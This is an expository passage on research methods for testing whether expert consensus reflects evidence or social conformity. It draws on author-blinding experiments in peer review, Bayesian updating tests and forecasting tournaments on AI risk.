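People may answer more carefully when their names are attached. Someone who expects colleagues to read their estimate might check the latest studies first, while an anonymous respondent might type the first number that comes to mind. To test whether care or social pressure explains the gap between named and anonymous answers, an investigator could also randomly select people in both groups to justify their answers in writing. If the gap disappears among those people, carelessness probably caused it. If it remains, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

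People may also speak publicly on behalf of an employer. A company scientist who presents the company's position at a hearing is not necessarily claiming to believe it. Researchers can also accept a model without believing it. A questionnaire can avoid some of this confusion by asking separately what respondents believe and what position they represent at work.

Anonymous answers can be insincere too. Someone who wants more money for their field might exaggerate a danger when nobody can hold them to the estimate.

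Social pressure could distort public statements about AI risk in either direction. An employee of an AI company might play down their fears in public, while someone whose friends and colleagues work on preventing a catastrophe might play down their doubts. If both happened equally often, the average public answer would match the average anonymous one even though many people were hiding their views. Investigators should therefore compare the full range of answers and look at each community separately.

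Even a true gap of zero does not rule out conformity. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students behind partitions still made many of the majority's errors. A researcher who adopts a view to fit in may also come to believe it, and will then give the same answer anonymously and in public.

Finding no gap is therefore only weak evidence that a consensus is evidence-driven. If 90% of evidence-driven fields and 50% of conformist ones would show no gap, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which would raise an investigator's probability that the consensus is evidence-driven from 50% to 64%. The comparison also cannot detect selection if the doubters have already left the field and never receive the questionnaire.

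## Experiments that hide who made the argument

Experimenters can test how far experts accept a conclusion because of its source by hiding or changing the name of the person who made the argument. They give the same text to three randomly chosen groups of readers. One group sees a prestigious author's name, another an unknown name, and the third no name. Because the text is the same, only the name or chance can explain a difference between the groups' verdicts.

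Let H, L and A be the shares of readers who accept the argument under the prestigious (high-status) name, the unknown (low-status) name and no name (anonymous). The total effect of the name splits into a bonus and a penalty:

H − L = (H − A) + (A − L)

Suppose 60% of toxicologists accept a report on a solvent under their director's name and 30% accept it under a newcomer's. If 30% accept it with no name, the director's name adds a bonus of 30 percentage points and the newcomer's name has no effect. If 60% accept it with no name, the director's name has no effect and the newcomer's brings a penalty of 30 points. Researchers need the anonymous version to tell whether a consensus is distorted by a bonus that helps a leader's mistakes spread or by a penalty that keeps out a newcomer's corrections.

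*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) discusses a famous early attempt that lacked a proper comparison. In a 1982 article, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting 12 published papers, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Because Peters and Ceci resubmitted nothing under the original names, the rejections could reflect either prejudice against unknown authors or journals choosing papers almost at random.

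### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber and colleagues used a finance paper that two economists had written together. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so its prestige could not explain any difference in the reviews. Each version of the manuscript named Smith or Inoua as corresponding author, or named nobody. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

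A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. Of the researchers who answered, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named Smith, 30.7% accepted an anonymous one and 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua. Only Smith's name made a statistically significant difference. To separate a name's effect on willingness to review from its effect on judgment, the experiment used anonymous invitations in three of its five conditions and revealed a name, if at all, only on the manuscript.

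| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |

Among reviewers whose invitations named no author, seeing Smith's name on the paper reduced the share recommending rejection by 26 percentage points (with a 95% margin of error of about 12), and seeing Inoua's name increased it by 17 points (with a margin of about 13). The experiment therefore found both a bonus for Smith's name and a penalty for Inoua's, but it was too small to show which is larger.

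When the invitation already named Inoua as the author, 52% of reviewers recommended rejection, close to the 48% for the anonymous paper. People who agree to review an unknown author's work are apparently more lenient. Because of this leniency, an experiment that named him in every invitation would have found almost no penalty for being unknown.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the manuscript higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person improves judgments of everything that person does. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, who never learned the reviewers' identities.

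The experiment used one paper in one field, and the contrast between its two authors was extreme. Smith is also light-skinned and Inoua dark-skinned, so racial prejudice may account for part of the difference. Reviewers knew they were taking part in a study of peer review, but not what it was testing.

### Smaller differences in prestige

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied more ordinary differences in prestige at a computer science conference. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by an estimated 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers with an author from a top university and 2.10 for papers with an author from a top company. A multiplier of 1.63 would raise a 30% chance of a favourable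 recommendation to 41%.

These estimates may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality, then checked whether the authors' status helped to predict the other reviewers' verdicts. But two blind reviewers measure quality poorly, since their scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, some of the effect of that quality would be mistaken for an effect of their names. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names favoured papers from top institutions. *The role of author identities in peer review* (2023) refers to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

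Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided both problems by assigning papers at random and comparing reviewers who saw applicants' names with reviewers who did not. At a neuroscience conference, 245 reviewers rated 657 submissions from 1 to 10. Students' submissions scored 0.53 points lower than those of more senior applicants when reviewers saw names, but only 0.18 points lower when they did not. The gap between applicants from top-20 institutions and those from lower-ranked ones fell from 0.79 to 0.54, so most of it remained when reviewers had only the text, and the drop could be due to chance.

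Names also seem to matter to the engineers who set technical standards for the internet. Announcements of their proposals sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack used these omissions to estimate that status signals explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between authors, according to *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023).

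Smirnova and colleagues themselves studied a gentler policy. Between November 2020 and December 2021, IOP Publishing began encouraging authors at its 57 physical science journals to anonymise their manuscripts, without checking whether they did. The journals adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They analysed 156,015 submissions:

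| First author's citations | Change in positive reviews | Change in acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4% | +5.6% |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8% | −4.6% |
| More than 100 | −1.0% (not significant) | −2.2% (not significant) |

Only 19% of the most-cited authors anonymised their work, so compulsory anonymity would probably have larger effects. When anonymity is voluntary and only unknown authors hide their names, reviewers can infer from a missing name that the author is unknown. The same could happen in an experiment, so readers should have reason to think that names are routinely left out.

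### Do names make experts agree?

When experts all know who made an argument, the same guess about the author may influence all their verdicts. If that guess is wrong, the verdicts all err in the same direction, and the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) found some evidence that authors' identities influence reviewers' scores. It analysed 5,027 papers submitted from 2017 to 2020 to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. After the switch, scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors but did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance rates did not change significantly either. Reviewers of the same paper generally disagreed more, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the loss of an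 easy cue that reviewers had shared.

Nobody randomised that switch, so the papers or reviewers may have changed at the same time. In Uchida's randomised experiment, hiding names did not significantly change how much reviewers disagreed. It is still unclear, then, how much of experts' agreement comes from seeing the same names.

Random disagreement between reviewers can also look like an effect of names. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had each of 530 conference submissions judged by at least three reviewers who saw the authors' names and at least three who did not. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. However, Boudreau notes that rankings were similarly unstable within each system, so much of the mismatch had nothing to do with names. Comparing one panel that sees names with one that doesn't cannot reveal this, so an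 experimenter also needs to compare two anonymous panels with each other.

Names still made some difference. Reviewers who saw them favoured submissions with senior co-authors and gave Asian first authors lower scores relative to white ones. But variation between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect", Timothy Pleskac said in the INFORMS press release *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). He suggested using a lottery to choose among the best submissions.

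Boudreau's review of peer-review experiments covers about 18 on hiding authors' names and concludes that names clearly affect verdicts, but not always in the same direction. At the *American Economic Review*, the acceptance rate was 14.1% when referees saw names and 10.6% when they did not. At the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers who did not see names were less likely to recommend rejection. Hiding names did not help them find mistakes, since reviewers in every condition found only about two of the eight errors that editors planted in the paper.

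### When a name is honest evidence

Experts who judge an argument differently when they know who made it are not necessarily conforming. If laureates usually write better papers, a reader with limited time should expect more from a laureate's paper. Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much more the reader should expect.

Suppose the quality of papers by authors of a certain standing follows a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². A reader's own impression of the text, s, equals the paper's true quality plus an unrelated error with variance σ². The reader's best estimate of the quality is:

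(1 − w)s + wm, where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

If the text stays the same, replacing an unknown name with a prestigious one should therefore raise the estimate by w times the difference between the two groups' means. Readers who see more of the content make smaller errors and should give the name less weight. The table assumes that prestigious authors' papers are 2 points better on average and that τ² is 1.

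| What readers see | Error variance (σ²) | Weight on the name (w) | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 points |
| Full paper | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 point |
| Full paper, data and code | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 points |

An investigator can test whether readers behave this way by randomly varying both the name and the amount of content shown. If the name's effect shrinks as readers see more, they are probably using it as evidence. If it stays at 1.6 points, they are either giving the name too much weight or not reading the extra material. Asking them a few questions about that material would help distinguish between these explanations.

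By this benchmark, even the large effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment could be rational. Suppose reviewers recommend rejection whenever their estimate falls below a fixed standard, and that σ² equals τ². Rejection rates of 65% and 23% would then be rational if the average paper by someone like Smith were better than about 87% of papers by people like Inoua, but nobody has measured whether it is.

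Later outcomes can help to show whether names contain information about quality that the text lacks. If they do, reviewers who see names should be better at predicting which papers succeed. Uchida followed the neuroscience submissions for five years and found that scores given with and without names predicted citations equally well. Well-known authors may attract citations whatever they write, which should have favoured the reviewers who saw names. The result suggests that these reviewers either gave names too much weight or used them for something other than judging quality.

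Uchida then asked reviewers at a later conference to predict how successful submissions would be, and used a statistical model to separate the causes of the original gaps. Students scored lower mainly because reviewers had goals other than quality, especially wanting an engaging talk, and partly because reviewers held mistaken beliefs about quality. Neither factor explained the higher scores of top institutions, which may reflect a preference for prestige itself.

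Evidence from economics suggests the opposite. Huber and colleagues describe a study of four leading journals in which David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers by prominent authors received substantially more citations than other submissions. Card and DellaVigna surveyed economists to check whether fame had inflated the citations, decided that it had not, and concluded that reviewers and editors held prolific authors to a higher standard.

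Readers who give too much weight to a prestigious name may still sincerely believe their verdicts. To test for conformity, an investigator can also randomise whether colleagues will see each reader's verdict. Suppose a prestigious name raises the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points when verdicts are private and by 25 when they are public. The additional 15 points are due to the audience, which suggests conformity, while the other 10 are more likely to be deference.

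### Readers who recognise the author

Removing a name does not always hide the author. Boudreau reports that referees correctly guessed the author for about 46% of the anonymous papers at the *American Economic Review*, and that 26% of reviewers in the *British Medical Journal* experiment named the authors. Well-known authors are easier to recognise. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.

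Recognition makes the effect of a name look smaller. If a share g of readers in the anonymous group recognise the author and react as they would to a printed name, then:

measured effect = (1 − g) × true effect

With g at 0.46, a true bonus of 20 points would look like one of about 11.

Excluding readers who recognise the author can bias the comparison. In the *British Medical Journal* experiment, hiding names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, and cut them by about 70% when the analysis left out reviewers who had identified the authors. People who recognise an author probably know the field better than those who don't, so excluding them makes the blinded and unblinded groups less comparable, though the second figure may still be closer to the true effect. Investigators should report both results and ask readers to guess the author after they have given their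 verdict. Uchida asked blind reviewers to do this. Most guesses were wrong, and leaving out the correct ones did not remove the effects of hiding names.

### Testing arguments about AI risk

Many well-known arguments about AI risk are closely associated with the people who made them, so an experiment would need new texts. It could work as follows:

1. A well-known researcher and an unknown one write a short argument together and agree that either name may appear on it alone. Some pairs argue that advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, and others argue that it almost certainly won't. The well-known authors might include Yoshua Bengio on the worried side and Yann LeCun on the sceptical side.
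2. The investigator recruits both worried and sceptical readers and asks each for their probability of a catastrophe before they read anything.
3. Each reader sees a text with the well-known name, the unknown name or no name, chosen at random.
4. Readers rate the argument's strength from 0 to 100, give their probability again and guess who wrote any anonymous text.

The experiment should also include texts that people on both sides can honestly sign, such as an explanation of how a particular safety test works. A worried researcher and an equally well-known sceptic could write one together, and the investigator could then show it under either name. If readers find the text more convincing under the name of the author who shares their view, fame can't explain the difference. They might be loyal to their own side, or they might sincerely think its experts are more reliable.

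The Bayesian benchmark may help separate those two explanations. Readers can check every step of a self-contained logical argument, but they have to trust an author who describes unpublished results from inside an AI company. Seeing the author's name should therefore change readers' judgments more for the unpublished results. If the name has just as much effect on judgments of the logical argument, even among readers who show they understood it, loyalty becomes a more likely explanation.

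If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would need about 100 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of a name. Detecting whether that effect differs by 10 points between worried and sceptical readers would take nearly 800 people in total, even with only two versions of the text. Fewer people would be needed if each rated several texts.

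## Whether beliefs respond to evidence or to status

Hiding an author's name shows how the name affects readers' judgments of a single text, but experts form their beliefs over years, from many studies and colleagues. To find out what changes those beliefs, an investigator can randomly vary the evidence and status signals that experts see, ask them in advance what would change their minds, or check whether their past forecasts moved more than new information could justify.

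### Randomising evidence and status signals

Suppose 200 toxicologists each state the probability that a solvent causes cancer. A new study suggests that it does, and a respected colleague has come to believe it. An investigator tosses two coins for each toxicologist, one to decide whether they read the study now or in a month, and the other to decide the same for hearing the colleague's opinion. A week later, everyone states a probability again. The investigator deceives nobody, because the study and the opinion are both real and everyone eventually receives both.

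The analysis uses the logarithm of the odds. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds the same amount to their logarithm wherever a person starts:

change in log-odds = a + b·E + c·S + d·(E × S) + error

E is 1 for people who have read the study and 0 for everyone else, and S is 1 for people who have heard the colleague's opinion. The coefficient b is the effect of the study alone, c is the effect of the opinion alone, and d is any extra effect of having both. Suppose the average changes are:

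| | Has not heard the opinion | Has heard the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Has not read the study | 0 | 0.9 |
| Has read the study | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Here b is 0.3, c is 0.9 and d is 0. Someone who started at 50% would move to 57% after only reading the study, or to 71% after only hearing the opinion. If the last figure were 1.8, d would be 0.6, and the study would mainly persuade people who knew that the colleague agreed with it.

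Even with 200 people, the estimates are rough. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is 0.39 for b and c and 0.55 for d, so the study's effect of 0.3 could be due to chance.

The investigator also has to know how large b should be. If the study's result was four times as likely when the solvent causes cancer as when it doesn't, b should be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the toxicologists would have moved only about a fifth as far as they should have.

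That would not prove conformity. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the study is strong evidence and the colleague's opinion is weak evidence, this tendency alone would make b too small and c too large. To check, the investigator could give some toxicologists ordinary evidence that is as weak as the colleague's opinion, such as a small pilot study, and compare the two effects.

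Nobody appears to have run this experiment on AI risk beliefs.

### Asking in advance what would change someone's mind

An expert may dispute how much a study ought to matter. The investigator can avoid that argument by letting experts set their own standard. This requires a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's belief about a larger question. Each expert states the probability of the larger claim, the probability that the crux event C will happen, and what they would believe about the claim in either case. The answers should satisfy:

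P(claim) = P(C) × P(claim | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(claim | not C)

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

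Once the answer is known, the investigator asks again. If the event happens and the person now says 20%, they have moved 5 of the 18.8 points they predicted, or 27%. People whose belief depends on what their colleagues think may hardly change their estimate until their colleagues change theirs.

Other news will have arrived in the meantime, so even a rational person may not end up at exactly 6.2%. But over many cruxes, a rational person's later beliefs should average out to what they said in advance. The investigator therefore needs many cruxes or many people, and should ask soon after each answer becomes known.

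### Comparing movement with uncertainty

If nobody recorded such promises, a series of old forecasts may still be informative. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

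The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief moves from π to π′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A rational forecaster who expects their estimate tomorrow to average 60% would already estimate 60% today. The expected value of π − π′ is therefore zero, and so is the expected value of the whole expression.

Suppose someone's probability that a solvent causes cancer goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Uncertainty, which is p(1 − p), rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.09. Movement exceeds this reduction by 0.27 − (−0.09) = 0.36.

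This looks erratic, but a rational person could do it. Imagine that whenever the belief is 20%, the next piece of news either raises it to 50% or rules the claim out. Whenever it is 50%, the news either lowers it to 20% or proves the claim. Since beliefs must not drift on average, the chance of going from 20% to 50% is 0.4, and the chance of going from 50% to 20% is 0.625. After at most three pieces of news, the possible paths are:

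| Path | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 20% → 50% → 100% | 15% | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 20% → 50% → 20% → 0% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 20% → 50% → 20% → 50% | 10% | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly zero. The erratic path occurs one time in ten, the highest rate possible for a rational forecaster. An investigator searching the records of a few hundred rational people could easily find several such paths.

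A single path of beliefs is suspicious by itself only if it moves an extreme amount. Movement can't be negative, and for a rational person who starts at 20% it should average no more than 0.16, so the chance that it exceeds 3.2 is at most 5%. Reaching 3.2 would take 36 swings between 20% and 50%. Very little movement in a single path can never rule out rationality, because there may have been no news.

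The test works better when applied to many paths together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess seems to be a lasting trait. Prices in a large sports-betting market nearly passed the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

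Careless answers can produce a false alarm. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of how language models update their beliefs, notes that random reporting errors add twice their variance to the expected movement at each step. If someone's reports are typically off by 5 percentage points, the errors add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 per step, or 0.12 over two years of monthly reports. That is three-quarters of the total movement expected from a rational person who starts at 20%.

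Excess movement would fit a community whose members change their minds with every fashionable essay. But the test doesn't show why anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who copies a rational leader will pass. So will someone who ignores all evidence and says 20% every year, because neither their belief nor their uncertainty changes.

The method also works poorly for some questions about AI. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only on data whose total movement is at least 3. A sceptic who goes from 0.10% to 0.12% adds 0.00000004 to that total, so reaching 3 would take 75 million such changes. Forecasts of an expected date, such as the year when AI will match human workers, can't be tested this way unless forecasters also report how uncertain they are. Whether a ten-year change is too large depends on how sure the forecaster was of the date.

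### A tournament of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to see whether arguments change beliefs about AI risk. According to a summary by Bridget Williams and the institute, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Some experts came from organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts did not represent their fields as a whole. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed them and wrote down the best arguments for higher and lower figures.

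Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. At the end, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

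Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Both findings can also be explained without this bias. People who think the danger lies decades away should make extreme forecasts only for that period, and someone who finds an argument compelling may expect others to accept it.

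Some participants described influences other than argument. The background material listed earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%, and mentioned well-known figures of around 10% from the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated those figures as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go higher. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. A biology expert admitted that on AI questions "I just went with what everyone else was predicting".

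These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment online, so they can't show how common such anchoring was. But the numbers people see can greatly affect their estimates. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of unlikely events. Organisers of a future tournament could measure how much earlier estimates influence experts by randomising which ones each participant sees.

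Participants also complained that many people hardly took part in the discussion, and that it covered too many questions to go deeply into any of them. If they were right, people might have failed to persuade each other because they barely engaged with each other's arguments.

### Eight weeks with the other side

To find out, the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to learn why. It ran in April and May 2023, and a version of the results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related fields. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The 22 participants read background material, argued online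 and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians:

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
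| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The last row also includes a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

The gap on catastrophe by 2100 shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds, as the concerned group's odds went from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so much of this movement had nothing to do with the other side's arguments.

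Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should reduce the gap by 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

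A cleverer question might do better, but probability theory limits how much. Two people who agree on how likely a crux is can't expect its answer to bring them closer. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 25% and Ben at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that METR will find such abilities. If it does, Ana will move to 45% and Ben to 4.2%, a gap of 40.8 points. If it doesn't, Ana will move to 20% and Ben to 0.2%, a gap of 19.8 points. The expected gap is 0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24 points, the same as now. Any expected convergence has to come from disagreement about the crux itself. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so near-term questions could do little to bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its summary of the project that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides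 would probably disagree less already.

For each group, one highly informative crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is informational influence. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something surprising. They acknowledge it could also be normative influence, and leave separating the two to future work. It might help to ask participants what they would believe if their peers changed their minds and explained why, but offered no reason the participants hadn't already considered. Anyone who would still move just as far is relying on their peers' judgment or approval, and an anonymous survey could help show which.

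### Different starting points

People who weigh evidence carefully can still fail to converge if they begin far apart. If a concerned participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise their estimates to 57% and 0.4%, even though both respond to it fully. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, and two months of discussion about events decades away is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

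The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same prior beliefs must agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. The two groups did not have the same prior beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led less intelligent ones to extinction. Each group already knew about the other's observation, so exchanging information would not remove the difference.

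The groups also disagreed about what counts as strong evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary suspected special pleading, unless the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because the historical record favours the other side. An investigator could test whether the difference extends to other subjects by giving both groups multi-step arguments on unrelated questions whose answers will soon be known.

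Priors still need scrutiny, because people could have picked them up from friends, a profession or an online community and would then defend them with perfect consistency. Conditional forecasts can at least distinguish a low prior from a refusal to update. If a sceptic says a finding of dangerous abilities would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the finding comes, a Bayesian would move to about 0.5% rather than find a new reason to stay at 0.1%. The same test applies to a concerned participant who says they would lower their estimate if the finding never comes. Most of the project's cruxes resolve in 2030, so most of these forecasts can't be checked until then.

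### What has moved since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, when the panel repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time. Panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

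| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' forecasts rose, whereas the experts' would have fallen if the two groups had only averaged their views. Something else must therefore have raised at least the experts' forecasts, and rapid progress in AI is the obvious candidate. The superforecasters' forecasts may have risen more because progress surprised them more, or because they were also deferring to the experts.

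Many individual forecasts moved, in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of the people whose forecasts changed probably answered inconsistently. The panel could estimate how many by asking the question twice within a week, since little would happen between the two answers.

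The scale counts both cures and disasters, so greater impact doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a direct question about danger. The median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). On this smaller kind of harm, superforecasters were no more sceptical than experts. The results include no earlier answers, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's view of the danger has changed.

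### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI have now met reality. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the expert panel, included his own forecasts:

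| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
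| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of the year he had switched to the faster trend, and his forecasts became more accurate. This is how a belief should respond to evidence, though we have only his own account of the change. Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

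Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In an evidence-driven community, sceptics of rapid progress should therefore have shortened their timelines, while those who wrote the fastest scenarios should have lengthened theirs.

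The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four concerned AI's performance on tests. Forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
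|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four surprises probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than expected. If so, they count as little more than one surprise, and they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1, but that requires the surprises to be independent. The same caution applies to Todd's table.

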